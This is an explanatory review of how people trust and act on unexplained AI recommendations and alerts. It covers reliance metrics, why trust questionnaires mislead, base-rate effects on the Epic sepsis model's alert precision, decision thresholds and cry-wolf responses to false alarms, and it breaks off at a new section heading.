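# User trust and compliance when AI recommendations and alerts cannot be explained

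## Opaque recommendations and alerts, and how trust in them is measured

An AI system is opaque to a user who cannot inspect or follow how it reached its output. Clinicians, lenders, fact-checkers and emergency managers now act on such outputs, and psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have studied for years how people use them. Because more trust is not always better, the useful measure is whether people follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

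A nurse on a night shift might see an alert on the ward computer that one patient is at high risk of getting sharply worse in the next few hours. The alert shows a number and a red bar but gives no reason, and the patient looked fine twenty minutes ago. The nurse can go to the bedside, call a doctor, or finish the medication round first.

A loan officer, for example, has mostly decided to approve an application. A panel beside the form shows an AI system's estimate that the applicant has a 31% chance of defaulting, with the word "decline" underneath. The screen doesn't show which of the applicant's details raised the estimate.

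The nurse has received an *alert*, an output that interrupts someone because something may need attention. People also draw conclusions from the system's silence between alerts. The loan officer has received a *recommendation*, which proposes a judgment on a case the user is already considering. Going against either one is an *override*.

### Where the opacity comes from

Some recommendations and alerts are opaque because the model is complex. It may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that its own developers cannot restate as a short list of reasons. Others are opaque because the vendor chooses to keep a formula secret that it could publish. In other cases, the developer could show which inputs mattered most, but nobody designed the interface to do it.

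Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, gives a slightly different list of sources of opacity. It also includes secrecy and the character and scale of machine learning, but its third source is technical illiteracy. Technical illiteracy matters less on the ward, because nurses aren't shown the code.

The remedy depends on why the system is opaque. A hospital can ask for a better screen, and a contract or a law can force a vendor to disclose how its system works. Complexity is harder to fix, because a short explanation of a complex model may oversimplify or misstate it, and the user has no easy way to notice. The nurse sees the same number and red bar whatever the cause.

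### Trust, compliance and reliance on silence

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They specify an attitude because earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act, which seemed to be partly why findings conflicted. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

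People often can't act on their trust in a system. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. A nurse may believe an alert completely but be holding up another patient when it arrives. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. Conversely, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a customer can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

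Too much trust and too little have both done damage. Lee and See recount how pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See want trust to match what the system can do.

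*Compliance* is the behaviour of acting as an alert or recommendation proposes. For alerts, Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished it from a second behaviour, *reliance*. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can cause the engine to fail. A pilot who acts when the warning light comes on is complying, while a pilot who takes no precautions against ice because the light is off is relying on the system. The same person can show one behaviour without the other. A pilot might ignore a light that flickers on every flight and still treat a dark panel as proof that there is no ice.

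How much users should comply with alerts depends on what share of the alerts are true, and how much the absence of an alert should reassure them depends on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent. Experiments can test whether false alarms and missed events separately damage users' compliance with alerts and their reliance on silence.

"Reliance" has another meaning, which is now more common in research on AI advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use it for behaviour that follows from a system's advice, which is close to what Meyer calls compliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that some authors extend the word to cover trust in automated systems generally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, puts a trust questionnaire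 under the heading "Subjective reliance".

From here on, "compliance" means acting as an alert or recommendation proposes, and "reliance on silence" means taking no precautions while a system gives no alert. Three common terms use "reliance" to describe how people respond to advice instead. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice, and *appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

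### Four outcomes when the user and the AI disagree

How often people follow advice does not show whether they were right to follow it. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often confuse the two, even though different ways of following advice affect decision quality differently.

Schemmer and colleagues have each participant judge a case alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. If the question has only two possible answers and the first judgment differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right. The participant can then keep the first judgment or switch, and either choice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

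In a hypothetical example, two groups of loan officers review past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. In each group, the officers' first judgment differs from the AI's advice in 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 of these and the officers are right in 40.

| First judgment | Advice | What the officer does | Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgment | Correct self-reliance | 35 | 20 |
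| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgment | Underreliance | 15 | 30 |
| | | | **Times the group followed the advice** | **50** | **50** |
| | | | **Correct final decisions** | **80** | **50** |

Both groups follow the advice half the time. Group A gets 80 cases right and Group B gets 50, about what Group B would expect from tossing a coin. Group B would do better by accepting every recommendation, since the advice is right in 60 cases, but its overreliance would double from 20 cases to 40. So a low rate of overreliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either.

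Schemmer and colleagues boil the four counts down to two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = correct reliance on the AI ÷ (correct reliance on the AI + underreliance)
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Group A scores 75% (45/60) on relative AI reliance and 87.5% (35/40) on relative self-reliance. Group B scores 50% on both. Either ratio means little alone, because a person who never looks at the advice scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance.

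A single reliance ratio can be misleading. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Among the 100 participants who got advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. These participants therefore switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong and 29.6% of the time when it was right. They usually kept their own answers in both cases, so the researchers seem too generous in reading the high self-reliance figure as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong.

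### What agreement leaves out

The scheme excludes every case in which the first judgment already matches the advice. If the loan officer means to decline, the panel recommends declining, and the officer declines, the record is the same whether the officer relied on the panel or never looked at it. Von Felten and colleagues write that reliance therefore cannot be inferred when the judgment and the advice agree.

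In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 298 participants played staff in a university support office and judged, with AI advice, which students were in danger of dropping out. Their final decisions matched the advice 73% of the time, but this overstates how much they deferred to it, because much of the agreement came from participants and the AI reaching the same answer separately. When participants who had first judged the case alone found that the AI disagreed, they changed their minds only 35% of the time.

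If the officer is wrong and the AI's advice repeats the mistake, the advice may have stopped the officer from reconsidering. Schemmer's ratios exclude such cases, but other researchers count them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three scoring methods. Ten experiments used an older method, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Ten used Schemmer's. Two used a method that scores all eight combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The same decision can therefore count as overreliance in one paper and be left out of another, so overreliance rates can't be reliably compared across papers without checking how each one counted.

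Asking participants for a first judgment may also change the behaviour under study. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to give a judgment before seeing the advice accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw it straight away.

The scheme suits the loan officer far better than the nurse, because an alert usually arrives before the user has formed any view of the case, leaving no first judgment to compare it with. For alerts, researchers need to measure instead how often people respond to true alerts, how often they respond to false ones, and what precautions they take while the system is silent.

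### Why a trust questionnaire is a weak substitute

All of this is laborious because researchers need cases with known answers, wrong advice as well as right, and ideally two decisions per case. A questionnaire takes only a few minutes. The fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* asks people to rate statements such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest" from 1 to 5. Answers like these record an attitude, which is how Lee and See define trust. They become a problem when a researcher or vendor presents them as evidence of good decisions.

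*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested that substitution directly. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI gave answers, some of them wrong, and explained them in two ways. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

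The researchers ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a *proxy task* that stands in for the real one and forces people to study the explanations. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw explanations. People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when the explanations used photographs than when they used ingredient lists (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale), while those doing the real task trusted it more with ingredient lists (3.68 versus 3.44).

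Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people using the photographs still got 63% of the answers right, compared with 48% for people using the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the trust ratings from the real task would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people using them caught fewer of the AI's errors.

Compared with recommendations alone, explanations of either kind raised both trust (from 3.17 to 3.56) and the share of correct answers (from 68% to 74%), so the trust ratings were informative here. In the other comparison they pointed in the wrong direction, which was clear only from the participants' decisions. The sample was small and the AI was simulated, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

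Schemmer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Participants who saw explanations made better use of correct advice than those who did not, with relative AI reliance of 38.9% against 29.6%, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups' average trust scores were 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this difference.

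In a 2026 study, Spillner and colleagues found that reported trust was only weakly correlated with behaviour. The correlation was 0.25 both for how often people ended up agreeing with the AI and for how often they switched to its answer, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. People who reported more trust tended to follow more advice, but a person's trust score is a poor guide to what that person will do. Participants who knew little about universities reported less trust than the others but accepted the advice just as often.

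Even a perfect correlation between trust and following advice would not solve the main problem, because it would not distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. Someone who trusts the system completely and accepts all its advice would fit the correlation.

Better questionnaires only partly help. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes S-TIAS, a three-item trust scale. Scores on it change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and they predict whether people intend to rely on it. In Lee and See's sequence, intention comes one step before action. The review concludes that a trust score, high or low, cannot by itself establish good judgment. Scores are useful for finding out whether staff will accept a tool at all, which is why Spillner and colleagues recommend collecting them alongside data on behaviour.

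One weakness of behavioural studies is their choice of participants. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers rather than professionals such as nurses or loan officers, and they often did tasks outside their expertise. About a third of the experiments also used a simulated AI.

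## Why most alerts can be false even when the model is accurate

When the event a model predicts is rare, most of its alerts can be false even if the model is good at telling patients at risk from everyone else. A nurse who needs to know how likely an alert is to be true can't judge that from the model's accuracy alone.

The best-documented example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. The US company Epic Systems developed the Epic Sepsis Model to run inside the electronic health records it sells. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's report that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still had version 1. Researchers outside the company have tested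 both versions on hundreds of thousands of patients.

### How a score becomes an alert

Every 15 minutes, version 2 gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on information such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it.

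Patients who go on to develop sepsis tend to score higher than those who don't, but the two groups' scores overlap. Some people in early sepsis still look well, and some with a fever and a racing heart have a different illness. Any threshold the hospital chooses will therefore misclassify some patients.

Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made under uncertainty, treats the overlap between the groups separately from the position of the threshold. Researchers usually measure the overlap with the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

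Moving the alert threshold changes the model's *sensitivity*, the share of real events that trigger an alert, and its *specificity*, the share of non-events that don't. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the hospital misses fewer cases but gets more false alarms.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this trade-off at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They ran version 2 of the model on 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 of which involved sepsis, without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of alerts were true. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, but only 11.4% of alerts were true.

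Those percentages mean that the lower threshold catches about 4,800 cases instead of 3,500, while false alerts rise from about 14,000 to about 37,000. That is about 18 more false alerts for each extra case caught. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, at least half of the alerts were false.

### How the base rate limits the share of true alerts

The share of alerts that are true is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the *base rate*, which is how common the event is among all the cases the system watches:

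PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all patients who get a true alert. The denominator is that share plus the share who get a false alert.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, again with the scores hidden from clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays, a base rate of 3.3%. The AUC was 0.86, which researchers generally consider good. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%.

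| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,072 | 27,471 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The PPV is 650 out of 4,480, or 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one. The model wrongly flagged only 12.4% of the patients without sepsis, but they outnumbered the patients with sepsis by almost 30 to 1.

If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would drop to about 5% at a base rate of 1% and rise to about 36% at a base rate of 10%. A hospital that runs the same model on a wider, healthier group of patients should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts, unless specificity improves.

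Catching more cases would not have helped much. If the model had caught all 1,049 cases, the PPV would still have been about 21%, because the 3,830 false alerts would remain. For half of the alerts to be true at the original sensitivity, specificity would have had to reach about 97.9%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classified about 87% of the Tufts stays correctly, but a system that never gave an alert would have classified 96.7% correctly while missing every true case.

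The *negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the share of patients without an alert who do not develop the condition. It can also mislead. The NPV at Tufts was 98.5%, but 96.7% of all patients never developed sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered a patient's risk only from 3.3% to about 1.5%. 399 patients, 38% of those with sepsis, had no advance alert.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high negative predictive value (NPV) can mean little. The study tested version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas and compared it with a simulated alert that went off at random. The random alert had an NPV of 98%, and the Epic model had 97.7%.

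The calculations for base rates of 1% and 10% assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, which is often untrue in practice. Among Tufts patients under 34, the base rate was 0.7%, yet the PPV was 22.9%. Among those over 69, the base rate was ten times higher, but the PPV was 13.7%. The difference in specificity, which was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older one, more than offset the difference in base rate.

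Sepsis is probably harder to identify among sicker patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study in which version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in very ill people. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

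The PPV also depends on what counts as sepsis. In the Mass General Brigham data, it was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, and 6.8% under the one the US government uses to judge hospital quality. The model ranked patients better under the government's definition (AUC 0.94 versus 0.89), but only 1.2% of visits met it, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3.

### Why the model looks worse when every prediction counts

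The 14.5% figure counts each hospital stay as one case. Staff work with a score that changes every 15 minutes, so Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the predictions one at a time. For each hour from the second onward, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. By this measure, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

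One reason is that false alerts repeat. Suppose a patient's score stays above 25 for six hours and the patient then goes home well. The count by hospital stay includes one false alert, while the hourly count includes at least six. The eight-hour limit also makes alerts more likely to be false, because a patient is usually less likely to develop sepsis within a given eight hours than at some point during the stay.

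Counting by hospital stay also makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score from the entire stay, but those stays left little time for a false alert because their median length was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUC calculated this way doesn't match any decision a clinician makes.

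The 24-to-1 ratio also differs somewhat from what a nurse would see, because it counts hours spent above the threshold, and few hospitals would send a new alert for each one. The count by stay is more useful if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, while the hourly count is better if each alert is supposed to bring someone to the bedside.

Wong and colleagues found that the share of false alerts depends on how soon sepsis must begin for an alert to count as correct. With the same model and threshold, staff at the University of Michigan would have to evaluate 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours, 35 if the limit were 12 hours, and eight if it were the rest of the hospital stay.

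Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped further, from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later, better-timed ones. For example, if an alert goes off two hours after admission and sepsis begins at hour 11, the alert counts as false because it came nine hours before onset. Muting then blocks every alert until hour 10, including the ones most likely to be useful.

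This pattern may be common because scores tend to be higher at the start of a stay. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. The simulation may still overstate the harm, because a nurse who checked the patient after the first alert might then watch them more closely, which the AUC doesn't measure.

Wong and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. They recommend muting anyway to reduce workload. A hospital that follows this advice should check which true alerts it loses, and might allow a new alert during those eight hours if the score rises sharply.

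### One model, four health systems

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of version 2 so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. To make the results comparable, the researchers found the threshold at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
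|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but only the third-highest PPV because sepsis was so rare there. Oregon had more sepsis than Emory, but Emory had fewer false alarms among patients without it, so their PPVs were almost the same.

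The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Nurses would have received fewer alerts, but the alerts would have looked the same, so nothing on their screens would have revealed the mistake.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

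The alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. Clinicians at all four systems could see them, and an alert may prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

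Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and threshold. At 60% sensitivity, PPV ranged from 13% to 26% for version 2 and from 7% to 14% for version 1. The AUC for version 1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The Tufts hospitals used the general version of the model without local tuning, and their PPV by hospital stay was near the bottom of the range for version 2.

### What went wrong with version 1

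Much of the Epic model's poor reputation comes from the earlier version. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It gave alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

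In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so it had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. When the model gave an alert at Michigan, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the hospital stay.

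Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and recalculated the results as they removed the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
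| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. When the researchers excluded scores from after treatment had begun, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Ostermayer and colleagues found a similar problem in Texas, where half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had started.

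Version 2 does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis. That fits their results for antibiotics and cultures, but when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of version 2's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore still come from clinicians' own suspicions.

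### When an alert that is usually false deserves a response

An alert with a low PPV can still be worth acting on. People evacuate a building when the fire alarm sounds, although most alarms are false, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying in a real fire could kill them.

Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors a formal version of this reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true. Let *B* be the net benefit of responding when the patient needs it, compared with doing nothing, and let *C* be the cost of responding when the patient doesn't. On average, responding is worthwhile when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

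p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule in different notation. When an alert comes with no other information, *p* is the PPV. If a needless response does 1 unit of harm and a needed one brings a net benefit of 20 units, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8%.

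The Tufts alert, with a PPV of 14.5%, passes easily. Out of 100 alerts, the 14.5 true ones add 290 units of benefit and the 85.5 false ones subtract 85.5. With the hourly PPV of 4%, however, the true alerts add only 80 units and the false ones subtract 96. Responding to the same model can therefore be worthwhile once per stay but not every hour. A repeat visit is also likely to bring less benefit than the first, which further weakens the case for hourly responses.

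Whether an alert is worth acting on depends on the response as well as the model. A quick look at the patient takes a few minutes, while unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects. If the benefit of a needed response is only five times the harm of a needless one, the cutoff rises to 16.7%, and the Tufts alert no longer meets it. Pauker and Kassirer therefore described two thresholds, one for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without further testing. For most sepsis alerts, the sensible response is probably to examine the patient or order a test before starting treatment.

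The values of *B* and *C* are judgments, and people will disagree about them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. His choice implies he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital that picks an alert threshold makes a similar judgment, even if no one writes it down.

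A hospital setting its threshold should apply the rule to the extra alerts that a lower threshold would add, because their PPV can be much lower than the average. At Mass General Brigham, 11.4% of all alerts were true at the threshold of 9, but only about 5% of the alerts added by moving down from the 60%-sensitivity threshold were true. With *B* at 20 and *C* at 1, those extra alerts are barely worth having.

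Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that the rule was designed for decisions where no further diagnostic information is available, but a nurse can usually look at the patient. The chance of sepsis may be well below the PPV if the patient is alert and talking, with normal vital signs, or well above it if the patient has become confused and is breathing fast.

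A true alert can also be worth very little, for example when a doctor has already started antibiotics. *B* is then close to zero, but the alert still raises the PPV. Many of version 1's true alerts came after treatment had started, so its PPV overstated its value to staff.

Finally, the calculation uses the same *C* for every alert. On a busy ward, the tenth needless check of a shift may do more harm than the first because it takes the nurse away from another patient. Frequent false alarms can also make staff slower to respond to the next alert.

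## How people respond to false alarms and missed events

People who have heard many false alarms often respond more slowly to the next one, or ignore it. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Its strength depends on how many alarms are false, how busy people are, and whether they can check an alarm before acting on it.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises two early experiments on how the share of true alarms affects people's responses. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, and found that people ignored more alarms when a smaller share were true.

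### All-or-nothing responding and probability matching

Most people in Bliss's experiment used something like *probability matching*: the percentage of alarms they responded to was close to the percentage that were true. About 10% used an all-or-nothing strategy, responding to every alarm when 75% were true and to none when 25% were.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true may feel like a sensible compromise, but it produces more mistakes than responding to every alarm when most are true or ignoring every alarm when most are false. Suppose 80% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which ones. Someone who responds to a random 80% of them will be right about 68% of alarms, 64% by responding to true ones (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% by ignoring false ones (0.2 × 0.2). Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 80% of the time. If only 30% of alarms are true, matching is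 right 58% of the time and ignoring them all is right 70% of the time.

These figures treat a missed event and a needless response as equally bad. When a miss is worse, the cost-benefit rule for alerts favours responding even at a low PPV. It still doesn't favour matching, because if all alarms look the same and every response is equally burdensome, then either every alarm is worth a response or none is.

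Manzey and colleagues studied these strategies in four experiments with 256 students. Each student played an operator in a chemical plant, where about six containers a minute passed a checkpoint. A monitoring system showed a green light if it classed the container as good and a red light if it classed it as faulty. The student could let the container pass or click a button to have it reworked, and had to do mental arithmetic at the same time to order chemicals. A right decision earned two points, and a wrong one lost two, whether the student passed a faulty container or reworked a good one. The points affected how much the students were paid.

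The system had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% for every participant. The researchers varied only how common faults were, from 5% to 81% of containers. This raised the PPV, the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered the NPV, the share of green lights that were correct, from 0.98 to 0.41. Students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer to mark their mistakes, and then saw the system's true figures.

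| Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Most common response at PPV 0.1 | At PPV 0.5 | At PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore | Respond to some | Comply |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Comply |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Comply |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Check | Comply |

When students had no way to check, those with a PPV of 0.1 ended up responding to about 16% of alarms, while those with a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 responded to almost all. On average this looks like probability matching, at least at the lower PPVs, but the individual records look different. Of the 35 students whose PPV was 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all of them.

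The students who mixed their responses didn't match their response rate closely to the PPV either. At a PPV of 0.5, they responded to 66% of alarms on average. Manzey and colleagues think the students were reluctant to ignore an alarm outright, even though they couldn't tell which alarms were true.

Ignoring the alarms made sense for the students whose alarms had a low positive predictive value (PPV), because it gave them the most correct decisions and left them more time for the arithmetic. A cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable response to poor alarms when a miss is no worse than a false alarm. In a real chemical plant, a miss could be far worse.

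### What a way to check changes

In the next experiment, students could open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false (a PPV of 0.1), no student ignored more than 90% of them, and most students checked nearly every one. As a result, these students made the most accurate decisions about alarms. They were correct on 98% of them, compared with 82% at a PPV of 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. Students who received mostly true alarms often skipped the check and reworked good containers. At a PPV of 0.9, they did slightly worse than the 90% they would have got by complying every time.

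Students also treated equal risks differently. Complying without a check at a PPV of 0.9 carried a 10% chance of a mistake, as did ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 0.1, and the penalty was two points in both cases. Many students took the first risk, but hardly any took the second. They may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than responding to a false alarm, whatever the points. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following a system than by ignoring it.

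Because checking took time, students completed about 61 chemical orders per block of 100 containers across the three lowest PPVs, compared with about 75 when they couldn't check. A rough calculation from the experiment's payments suggests that eight seconds of arithmetic was worth a little over one point. At a PPV of 0.1, a check gained 0.4 points on average over ignoring the alarm, so it wasn't worth the time. At 0.3 it about broke even, and at 0.5 it was clearly worth the time. If a missed fault had lost students 20 points instead of two, checking would have been worth the time at all three PPVs.

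Making the check longer had surprisingly little effect. When it took about 14 seconds, students checked slightly less often at every positive predictive value, but only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Giving students extra work had a larger effect. In the last experiment, a check again took eight seconds, but students also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, students complied with most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Giving nurses a good way to check alerts may therefore have little benefit if they have no time to use it.

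People may also check a system's alerts less as they get used to it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students use a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while also looking for people in photographs from a simulated drone. An automated aid flagged possible threats, and 70% of its alerts were true. Students could check the photographs, but had to leave the joystick task to do it. Over 100 trials, the share of alerts they followed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last.

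That average also hid a split. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students were following alerts without looking either more than 90% of the time or less than 10% of the time, with about half in each group. A hospital that measures only a ward's average response rate could mistake these two opposite habits for moderate caution.

The students' scores for finding threats barely changed over the session, while their joystick scores rose by about 29%. Practice probably explains some of that rise, but the students also spent more time on the joystick task. Looking for threats less often seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because the aid was fairly accurate.

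### Whether false alarms also damage reliance on silence

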